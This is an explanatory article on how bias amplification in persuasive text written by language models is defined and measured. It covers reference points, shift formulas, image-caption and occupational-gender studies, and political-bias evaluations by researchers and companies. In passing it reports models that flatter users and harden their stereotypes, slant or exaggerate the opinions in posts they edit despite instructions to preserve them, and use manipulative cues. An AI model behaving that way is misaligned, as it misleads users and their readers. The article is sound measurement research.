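# Bias amplification in persuasive text written by language models, and how it is measured

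## Persuasion, slant and amplification: the basic ideas

Bias amplification in persuasive text occurs when a language model produces text that is more slanted, extreme or stereotyped than what it started from. A language model is a program that has learned to write from a vast body of text. Research on bias amplification draws on two older fields, the study of bias in machine-learning systems and the study of how messages change people's minds. The problem affects many people, since hundreds of millions now use AI to help them write, as Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues note in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026).

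*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who is mildly in favour of AI in schools and drafts a post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." Before publishing, the writer clicks a button labelled "Improve my post". The new version contains a call to embrace the technology and a promise that it will "revolutionize education for every student". The writer accepts it because it is livelier than the draft. LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years before withdrawing it.

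### Three things that "bias" can mean

Someone who calls that edit biased might mean political slant, a systematic lean of a set of texts towards one side of an issue. A single edited post cannot show slant, so a researcher also has to test the button on posts by people who want AI kept out of classrooms. If it makes supporters' posts more enthusiastic and opponents' posts milder, the model leans towards AI in schools.

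A model may instead exaggerate whatever view the writer already holds. Suppose a supporter's draft scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and an opponent's draft scores 0.4. If the edited versions score 0.8 and 0.2, both people sound more extreme, but the average is unchanged, so there is no slant. If they score 0.7 and 0.5, the model has pushed both towards "in favour", and the opponent now sounds neutral. A large British experiment by Röttger and colleagues found evidence of exaggeration in practice. Readers judged writers to be more extreme when AI had helped with the writing.

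Stereotypes about groups are a separate matter and need not involve a political side. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the example of Hans, a 50-year-old metal fabricator in Stuttgart who fears that employers are passing over people like him for younger workers. He asks a model instructed to speak as Hans about the outlook for experienced fabricators. The model agrees with him, cites unnamed management surveys, and adds that most of the growing jobs will go to tech-savvy newcomers, which turns one man's worry into a general claim about older workers. The example also illustrates sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance.

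Roy defines bias as systematic misrepresentation or distortion that unfairly favours particular groups, ideas or perspectives. This definition covers all of the above and seems a reasonable description of what is wrong with biased text. It is less helpful for measurement, because a reader cannot tell from a single score based on it which of the three problems a model has.

### Amplified compared with what?

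Amplification is a comparison, and the claim that a model amplifies bias means nothing until someone names what the output is being compared with. That is the reference point. Researchers use at least five:

- A person's original text. Tsirtsis and colleagues score a post before and after the model edits it.
- The user's stated view. In the case of Hans, this is the worry he voiced before asking his question.
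- The training data. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) asks whether models that caption images write more biased captions than the human-written ones they learned from. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with the automatic scoring of English learners, defines amplification in the same spirit: the gap between groups in the model's predictions exceeds the gap in the training data.
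- An earlier model generation. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trains a small model repeatedly on text of the model's own making and tests for gender stereotypes along the way.
- A neutral prompt. Roy compares a model's answers to prompts that press it to side with the user against its answers to prompts that do not.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. The improved post about schools is clearly stronger than the draft, but it might be milder than the post the same model would write about AI in education without a draft.

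General claims about amplification often treat several of these comparisons as one. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models' biases are typically stronger than those of their training data and of the people who wrote it, and that many are growing with each new generation of models. It adds that some biases, such as a preference for machine-written text over human text, probably did not come from the data. These claims could all be true, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a model can give more stereotyped answers than a sample of people without being more stereotyped than its training data, which may contain far worse than those people would say.

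Outsiders can rarely compare the best-known chat models with their training data. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe developers' disclosures about this data as limited and inconsistent. This is probably one reason research on persuasive text so often starts from a person's draft or a neutral prompt, which any researcher can obtain.

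### Persuasion, manipulation and one-sidedness

Persuasion here means influencing what someone believes or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) divides it into two main kinds, rational persuasion and manipulation. A Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), builds on the same scheme. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses that person's judgment, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes in its review of the field that some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind.

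It is hard to say whether the improved post is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists exaggerating an option's advantages among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, so the post may qualify. But philosophers have not settled what makes a tactic manipulative. If manipulation must bypass reason entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything in ordinary life counts. If it must be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. Selective use of facts is hard to classify under any definition. A text can contain only true statements and still leave out everything inconvenient, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives this as a case where there may be no bright line.

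Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, so applying the term also requires establishing intent. The person who clicked the button only wanted a better post, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions in the relevant sense. It is more practical to measure what the text contains and how it affects readers, since neither depends on intent.

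These two measurements can disagree. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative cues in messages written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and recorded whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, though success included any change of mind, even one produced by a good argument. Counting manipulative cues therefore cannot replace testing a text on readers. Such tests usually measure the belief shift, which is the change in a reader's agreement with a proposition from before to after reading.

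The same caution applies to one-sidedness, the degree to which a text leaves out or dismisses the case for the other side, whichever side it takes. A one-sided text need not come from a slanted model, because a model that writes equally lopsided essays for whichever side the user requests has no overall lean. *Differential Bias* (2022) treats one-sidedness as an imbalance between arguments for and against, and asks people to compare pairs of texts that differ in that balance. Even counting arguments involves judgment. One participant, comparing two texts on globalization, objected that at least one argument could count for either side, depending on the reader's starting point.

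Older experiments with human messages found that a message that raises the opposing case and rebuts it tends to persuade more than a one-sided message, while one that leaves the opposing case unanswered tends to persuade less. These differences are small on average, and their direction is not consistent across settings. A model could therefore become more one-sided without becoming more persuasive.

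### Where the exaggeration might come from

Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training that give chat models their habits. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and, presumably, a good share of the opinions and stereotypes in its sources. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kinds of answers they liked. In practice, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions are used as the scores in training.

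People do not always prefer accurate text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write some answers in a cautious tone and others in an authoritative one, then asked paid raters to judge them. More assertive answers tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters also missed factual errors that the researchers had found in their own careful check, and they missed more when the text was assertive. The researchers also found that Llama 2, a chat model trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

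Newer models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the strongest available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began by admitting doubt. When the correct answer included the admission of doubt, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

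Röttger and colleagues think the distortions they observed most likely arise because developers tune models to produce what raters favour, and raters may favour text that seems well informed, confident or upbeat. The improved post about schools fits that description well. The evidence for this explanation is good but circumstantial. Fein and colleagues used questions that have right answers, such as school mathematics, and nobody in these studies traced an exaggerated political opinion back to ratings.

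The explanation is also incomplete. A preference for confident prose would make supporters sound keener and opponents sound firmer, but it would not explain why a model pulls both towards the same side. The training text is a more plausible cause of that. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in largely similar directions, and suggest that the companies may have trained them on much the same internet data.

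### The measuring tools, and what they have to settle

The term "system prompt" comes up in nearly every experiment. It means a short instruction, usually placed before the user's message, that sets how the model should behave. The user often never sees it. Tsirtsis and colleagues used one to tell their models to preserve the voice and meaning of each original post. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, which suggests that a sensible instruction doesn't guarantee a faithful edit.

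A stance score measures how far a text favours or opposes a proposition, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People or software can assign it. Tsirtsis and colleagues used five classifiers for each topic, which compare a new post with human-written posts for and against and return a degree of confidence that it is in favour. Confidence is an imperfect stand-in for strength of opinion, because an edit that only made a muddled post clearer could raise its score.

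A model judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's text. Roy used several to decide whether answers were biased. Tsirtsis and colleagues used one when their classifiers did poorly on neutral statements about abortion. Judges are cheap and fast, but they are trained in much the same way as the models they assess and may share their leanings. To limit this risk, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave their judge five human-written examples of each label.

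With these tools, a researcher can test whether a model's text is more slanted or more extreme than its source, and whether it changes more minds. Even if it does both, the added slant may not be what persuades people. The model might also write more clearly, and the clarity could explain all of the extra persuasion. Researchers can also ask whether the effect builds up over time, since other people read and answer an edited post, perhaps with help from the same model, and some of what they write may end up in the next model's training data.

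## Choosing a reference point and computing the change

Suppose a researcher has a set of posts, a model's rewritten version of each, and a stance score between 0 and 1 for every text. Let x be the score of an original and y the score of its rewritten version. Two averages over the pairs describe what the model did:

directional shift = average of (y − x)

extremity shift = average of (|y − 0.5| − |x − 0.5|)

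The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, so |0.3 − 0.5| is 0.2. A positive directional shift means the new versions are more favourable on average, while a positive extremity shift means they are further from the neutral midpoint, on either side.

### Four posts and three rewrites

In this invented example, two supporters and two opponents of a proposal each write a post, and three models rewrite all four.

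| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Directional shift | Extremity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Rewrite A | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Rewrite B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Rewrite C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.075 |

Rewrite A exaggerates both sides equally, so the directional shift is zero, but the average distance from the midpoint doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. Researchers who reported only directional shift would conclude that the model had not changed the opinions.

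Rewrite B adds 0.10 to every post's score. This moves supporting posts further from the midpoint and opposing posts closer to it by the same amount, so a study that reported only extremity shift would find no change, even though Post 3 no longer expresses an opinion. Rewrite C weakens the opinion in every post, but it looks the same as A if only directional shift is measured.

A simple safeguard is to report the average change separately for each side. For A, the average change is +0.15 among supporters and −0.15 among opponents; for B, it is +0.10 in both groups. If the groups are equally large and no post crosses the midpoint, the directional shift is half the sum of the two averages, and the extremity shift is half the difference between them (supporters minus opponents).

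The groups need to be the same size. If three quarters of the posts had come from supporters, the exaggeration in A would have produced a directional shift of +0.075, and the model would have looked slanted. Tsirtsis and colleagues guarded against this by drawing balanced samples of supporting and opposing posts and including each post's original side in their statistical analysis.

### Comparing whole bodies of text

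Often a model's output has no original text to pair it with, as when the model invents a story about a nurse, so there is no pairwise difference to compute. Researchers can still compare how often a group appears in the model's output with how often it appeared in the training data, which gives a corpus-level measure of amplification.

This approach comes from research on images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a program to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, which is one group's share of the people doing it:

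b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking ÷ images of women or men cooking

This score was 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the program's predictions for new images, so the program had amplified the association by 0.18. The 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's and men's shares. To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues took the group that made up more than half of the training examples for each activity, subtracted its training share from its predicted share, and averaged the results. The mean amplification was 0.05 across all activities and 0.072 across those where one group made up more than 70% of the training examples.

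With two groups, this is the extremity shift applied to shares, as long as the same group stays in the majority. Women's share of the cooks rose from 0.16 above an even split to 0.34 above it.

A program can exaggerate patterns in the data it learned to imitate. If two thirds of the cooks in that data are women, a program that always makes the most likely guess will label the cook in every unclear photograph a woman. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built an artificial image task to investigate when this happens. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the program had to classify. Its strength also varied with the program's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, the amount of training data, and the stage of training, so a single amplification figure applies only to a particular model at a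 particular stage of training.

Language models also tend to settle on the most likely answer. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. A model could treat opinions the same way. If 60% of the essays it learned from support a policy, it might support the policy in every essay it writes.

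### Corrections to the original measure

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes several faults in the 2017 measure. One is that it ignores how common each group is overall. One photograph collection had about 2.5 men for every woman. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, a smaller share than in the whole collection, but the measure treated ovens as a male object. When the program strengthened the real association, between ovens and women, the measure recorded a fall in bias of 0.10.

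Another fault is that it merges two kinds of error. A program may wrongly predict a keyboard because the picture shows a man, or wrongly predict a man because the picture shows a keyboard. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 0.70 in training to 0.83 in the predictions entirely because of the second error. The program predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. Wang and Russakovsky therefore compute a separate score for each kind of error. They count a change as amplification if it strengthens an association in the training data, after allowing for how common each group is. Their word "directional" refers to whether the error runs from person to object or from object to person, not to directional shift as defined above.

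They also found that the program reported men in 75.6% of images, although only 71.2% contained them. When they adjusted its cut-off to make the two rates match, amplification on the old measure dropped from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of the apparent amplification in that dataset depended on the cut-off.

Later measures have had problems too. *DPA* (2024) tests such measures on simulated data with a known amount of bias. Wang and Russakovsky's measure gave zero whenever the training data were balanced, however biased the model was, because it takes its sign from an existing association and balanced data have none. The measure in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), which extends the approach to combinations of attributes, reported amplification in every scenario, including those where bias had fallen. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* notes that one measure for image captions gives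 inconsistent results depending on the program that converts sentences into numbers. It seems wise to test any such measure on simulated data, where the amount of bias is known, before trusting it on a real model.

Researchers can also easily confuse direction with size. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the language model OLMo 7B with its training text across 220 occupations. They subtracted women's share in the training text from women's share in the output and called a positive average "amplification". By the definitions used here, this is a directional shift. Under their measure, a rise in female engineers from 20% to 40% would count as amplified bias. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the training text, so a fall in women's share mostly meant stronger stereotypes. As a result, the paper describes the same finding as amplifying bias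 in the abstract and "de-amplifying" women in the body.

Van der Linden and colleagues use a regression to separate a group's overall over- or underrepresentation from exaggerated differences between occupations. They plot each group's share in the model's profiles against its real share of the American workforce, with one point per occupation, and fit a line. The height of the line at a typical occupation shows whether the model over- or underrepresents the group in general. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates how much the group's share differs between occupations. White workers were underrepresented by about 32 percentage points at the typical occupation, yet their slope was well above 1, so the model both reduced their overall share and exaggerated how much it varies between occupations. For the four posts, the same method gives a slope of 1.9 for Rewrite A, 1 for B and 0.5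 for C, and only B's line is too high at the midpoint.

### Which reference point answers which question

To see how much the baseline matters, Wang and Russakovsky gave an older language model sentences that mentioned an occupation and had it fill in a pronoun. They then scored the same outputs against four baselines. Amplification was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.091 against an even split that included "they", +0.037 against English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The same outputs could therefore be used to call the model biased or to defend it, depending on the baseline.

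More recent work shows that all such results can be informative. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. They asked for stories about workers without stating the workers' gender.

- Compared with the base model, the final version had 3.14 times the odds of making the worker a woman. If the base model had done so half the time, this would raise the share to about 76%.
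- In the data for the first stage of post-training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations studied were mostly male. These data cannot explain the change.
- Compared with US labour statistics, the model chose women too often for all but the most male-dominated occupations.

The base model cannot follow instructions, so it was given the opening of a story to complete, while the later versions were given a request. Some of the first increase in the odds, to 2.31, may therefore come from the change of prompt. The later increase from 2.31 to 3.14 does not have this problem, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Gadhia and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a reference point, not a target, because a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce whatever is unfair about the labour market.

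When a model edits persuasive text, comparing the result with **the person's original** shows whether the edit changed what the person was saying. This is the tightest comparison, because both texts share a topic, author and occasion. It does not show where the model's habits came from.

**The user's stated view** is useful in conversations where there is no draft, and shows whether the model goes further than the user did. If someone rates their support at 7 out of 10 and a classifier scores the model's reply at 0.8, subtracting 0.7 from 0.8 doesn't mean much because the two scales are different. Having the user write a sentence or two and scoring both texts with the same tool works better.

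Comparing a model's output with its **training data** shows whether the model added bias or only reproduced bias already in the data. The texts compared have to be similar, which is hard to arrange. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, at first found that the image generator Stable Diffusion amplified gender imbalances in occupations by 12.57 percentage points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics, whereas the researchers' prompts never mentioned gender. Amplification fell to 4.35 points when they kept only gender-free captions that resembled their prompts, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. Most of the original result therefore came from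 comparing unlike texts. The same could easily happen with opinions if, for instance, a researcher compared a model's short answer about gun control with campaign leaflets and forum arguments in its training data.

Using **an earlier model generation** as the reference point isolates the effect of the latest training, as long as the prompts stay the same. The measured change also depends on which earlier version the researcher picks. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, one measure of gender bias had already risen from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on human-written biographies, before the model was trained on any machine-written ones.

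Using the model's response to **a neutral prompt** as the reference point measures how much bias an instruction or a pushy user adds, but it misses any bias in the model's default answer. If the default answer already scores 0.70 and the answer under pressure scores 0.75, the measured shift is only 0.05, even though most of the bias was there by default.

### What distorts the numbers

Even with a sensible reference point, several things can produce a shift that isn't there or hide one that is.

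Because the scale runs from 0 to 1, a post that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Suppose that the supporters in a sample write forcefully, at 0.95, while the opponents write mildly, at 0.40, and the model exaggerates both. The supporters might go up by 0.05 and the opponents down by 0.20. The directional shift would then be −0.075, which would wrongly suggest that the model leans against the proposal. One remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. Van der Linden and colleagues do this with their shares. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.93 counts about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.60. But going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for even more, so small fluctuations in a classifier's scores near the ends can dominate the average.

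A researcher could instead select posts with suitable starting scores, but this can introduce regression to the mean. Suppose every post in a batch should score 0.60, but quirks of wording lead the classifier to give half of them 0.75 and the other half 0.45. A researcher who keeps only posts above 0.70 will keep the overrated half. Rewriting removes the original quirks, so if the model preserves every opinion, the new versions will average 0.60 and the model will appear to have moderated the posts by 0.15. Selecting posts that score close to 0.5 has the opposite effect. New errors can hardly bring those scores any closer to the midpoint, so the model appears to exaggerate.

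Tsirtsis and colleagues kept only originals that their classifiers had placed on the correct side. This removes some supporters' posts that were scored too low and some opponents' posts that were scored too high, so it probably makes the models look a little more moderate than they are. It is less likely to create a false lean toward one side, since the errors should roughly cancel unless the classifiers made more mistakes on one side than the other. Having people rewrite some of the posts without changing the opinion would show how far scores move when only the wording changes.

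Researchers sometimes drop outputs that end up on the other side of the issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues did so in their main analysis, reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicts them. This is fair for estimating what reaches readers, but it removes the largest changes. Suppose a post at 0.40 has three rewrites, at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. The average shift is +0.083. Without the 0.70 rewrite, which switched sides, it is −0.025. Such switches can be common. For the model Gemma 3 12B, 61% of the rewritten posts against feminism came out in favour, while fewer than 1% went the other way. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the analysis with these posts included and reached similar conclusions.

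The same issue affects corpus-level measures. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose majority gender changed between the training data and the output. A similar exclusion would remove 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model in van der Linden and colleagues' data. Chefs would be excluded for all four models, which made them mostly female, although 23% of chefs in the US workforce are women.

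Refusals also remove texts. Models tend to refuse to edit offensive posts, so if these are more common on one side, that side's average will be based on its politer posts. Of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested on rewriting, eight refused less than 2% of the time, but one refused 8.9%. Comparing that model with the others is safest on posts that all nine edited. Discarding unclassifiable outputs has a similar effect. Thaler and colleagues left out texts with no gendered words or with words for both genders, so a model that learned to write about engineers without mentioning gender would not score as less biased.

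A final problem is counting the same evidence more than once. Language models give varied answers, so researchers ask for several. Tsirtsis and colleagues used three prompts and five responses per prompt, or 15 outputs for each post. With 400 posts, that makes up to 6,000 outputs, but they are not independent. If the model misreads an oddly worded post once, it will probably misread it most of the time. In the extreme case where all 15 outputs from each post shift by the same amount, the researcher has only 400 observations, and treating them as 6,000 would make the margin of error almost four times too small.

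A mixed-effects model deals with this by splitting each output's shift into an average bias across all texts, an amount specific to the original post, an amount specific to the prompt, and leftover noise. It estimates from the data how much posts differ from one another. If outputs from the same post are nearly identical, extra outputs add almost no precision to the estimated average, and only more posts will help. Each output counts nearly in full if outputs from the same post vary as much as those from different posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model of this kind. Gadhia and colleagues adjusted their margins of error because their 9,600 stories without a stated gender came from only 30 worker profiles. Neither method can make up for a lack of variety, and three prompts are too few to show much about how the results would change with a fourth.

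A cruder solution is to average the outputs for each post and analyse one number per post. This works for directional shift, but for extremity shift the researcher has to compute each output's distance from the midpoint *before* averaging. Otherwise, a neutral post that the model rewrites once at 0.30 and once at 0.70 will appear unchanged.

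## Collecting arguments on both sides and scoring them

Every calculation above starts from a stance score. To get one, a researcher has to have a model write about an issue much as it would in ordinary use, then find a reliable way to score the text.

### Why questionnaires are a poor guide

Early studies of political bias mostly gave models questionnaires designed for people, often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores economic and social views separately. These studies generally placed models left of centre, as *MillStone* (2025) notes in a short review.

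The quiz is a weak instrument. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object in *Only a Little to the Left* that its makers have documented little of how they developed it, and that it contains loaded and irrelevant items, including one about astrology. They tested 11 models on 89 statements, some from the quiz and some from long-running academic surveys of social values, using 30 wordings for each statement. Ten of the wordings reversed the statement's political meaning, to detect models that agree with both a claim and its opposite. Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, but the quiz exaggerated the lean of some, including GPT-3.5, and changes of wording affected the results considerably.

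Multiple-choice questionnaires also rule out some of the most important behaviours of a chat model. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, observe that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinion must pick an option on a questionnaire, and the researcher then records that pick as a preference. The model also cannot drift towards the user's view, because there is no user.

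Some evidence supports questionnaires. *MillStone* cites work by Moore and colleagues (2024), who found that large models judged a given topic consistently across paraphrases, languages and types of question, sometimes more consistently than people. But consistent answers to a questionnaire don't show which arguments the model will put in an essay. A model could choose "neutral" on a carbon tax and then list four benefits and no costs when someone asks for a blog post about it.

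### Realistic writing tasks

The main replacement for questionnaires is to ask models for the kinds of text that people actually request. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chat models. They filtered these for political topics and requests for writing help, then had annotators replace the issue in each request with a blank. This produced 3,916 templates, which kept the original spelling mistakes. They combined the templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad") framing, to make about 2.49 million prompts.

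The number of phrasings matters because the genre of a text affects its stance. A manifesto will usually be more one-sided than an explanation, whatever the model's bias on the issue. If a model's essays, raps, speeches and letters all favour a policy, the lean is probably tied to the issue rather than the genre. The construction of the prompts can still affect stance, and *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats it as a separate possible confound.

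Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates. They sorted the responses into five categories, from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con", plus a sixth for refusals. They counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category. Every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the 212 neutrally framed issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of them and took a side on 111 of those. Some of these leanings are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

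For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the texts with the answers of American visitors to a political quiz website. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them, and more extreme than the voters of either party on 10. For instance, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but in every model the share of texts against it exceeded the share for it by about 50 percentage points. This is amplification relative to a population of voters. However, the measure counts how many texts take each side, not how strongly they argue, so a model could score as extreme by writing many mild texts on the same side.

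*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, applied the method to much newer models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The team translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 proposals, most of them from online voter guides. With three framings and six models, this produced 148,302 requests. When the prompt did not specify a side, at least half of the texts by OpenAI's model were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly texts with no opposing argument on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 38. These texts always favoured the proposal. No model wrote mostly critical texts about any proposal.

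The prompts probably explain much of that pattern. The paper's example of a "neutral" prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already one-sided. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading the lack of critical majorities as political support.

Two proposals about gender show why the direction of the wording matters. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok scored −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second. Grok's scores look like a conservative lean, while the other models' scores look more like a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes.

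Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the press release for the study, summed up the results in its title. However, a score in the middle can come from balanced texts or from a mix of texts on opposing sides. Grok's score for a third legal gender, for example, is an average of 25 balanced texts, 11 purely in favour, 20 purely against and some milder ones. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though no difference between parties was statistically significant. Because the voter guides gave parties no neutral option, a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would come out closest to whichever party held the mildest views.

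### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

Paired prompts avoid the need for a truly neutral prompt, which is hard to write. The researcher sends two requests that are identical except for the side they name, then compares the answers. If the essays for and against a policy are equally good, the model shows no slant on that policy.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers mainly for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

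The test also measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did this most often, in 46% of its answers, so a model can be highly even-handed even when over half of its answers don't acknowledge the other side.

The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama's 66% means that it often treated the two sides unequally, but it could have favoured one side overall or each side about equally. To measure slant, a researcher would have to record which answer in each uneven pair was better. The comparison between companies is also a little unfair, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The Claude models ran with their public system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

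OpenAI built its test around the tone of the question. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version for each side. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
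- "user escalation", or mirroring and amplifying the political stance in the prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

User escalation is very close to bias amplification, with the user's stated view as the reference point. If someone describes immigration as an invasion and the model replies in even stronger terms, the model has escalated. But the published score is a penalty, not a stance score, so it doesn't measure how far the model went beyond the user's view.

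OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones. Escalation was one of the three most common faults. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3).

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and homework. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

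### How refusals and unequal effort create slant

Suppose that 100 people ask a model for an essay supporting a policy and 100 ask for one opposing it. The model refuses 5 of the supporting requests and 30 of the opposing ones. Every essay it writes follows the request, so the supporting essays score 0.9 and the opposing ones 0.1. Readers then see 95 supporting essays and 70 opposing ones. The average stance score is 0.56, and 58% of the essays favour the policy, although no single essay is at fault.

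An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses one side more often than the other. Llama 4 refused 9% of the requests in Anthropic's test, which could mean 9% on each side or 18% on one and none on the other. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the names of countries in questions about international conflicts, sensibly counts a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model answers the same question about the other country.

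Researchers can also remove refusals from their data by accident. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) retried a prompt up to five times if the first attempt produced a refusal or an unusable answer. Retrying yields more data about stance, but a real user might give up after the first attempt. The paper therefore also reports refusal rates from before the retries, as any study that retries prompts should.

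Blank answers deserve as much attention as refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues classified only 2.9% of DeepSeek's texts as refusals, but 7% of the requests to DeepSeek produced no visible text, almost always because the model had hit its length limit. If blank answers were more common for some topics or framings than others, they could have affected the results more than the refusals did.

Models may also comply more readily with requests to argue one side. In Bruinsma and colleagues' study, the six models followed instructions to oppose a proposal 97% to 99% of the time, but instructions to support one only 83% to 93% of the time. The proposals came from both left and right, so the models might lean against change in general. Röttger and colleagues found that the more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on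 request, with a correlation of −0.65. This pattern is more worrying because people who disagree with the model's default view get the weakest help.

Unequal effort is harder to detect. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, both texts may be entirely one-sided and receive equal and opposite stance scores. Researchers have to compare the two texts on other features, such as length, the number of distinct arguments, the evidence and the concessions.

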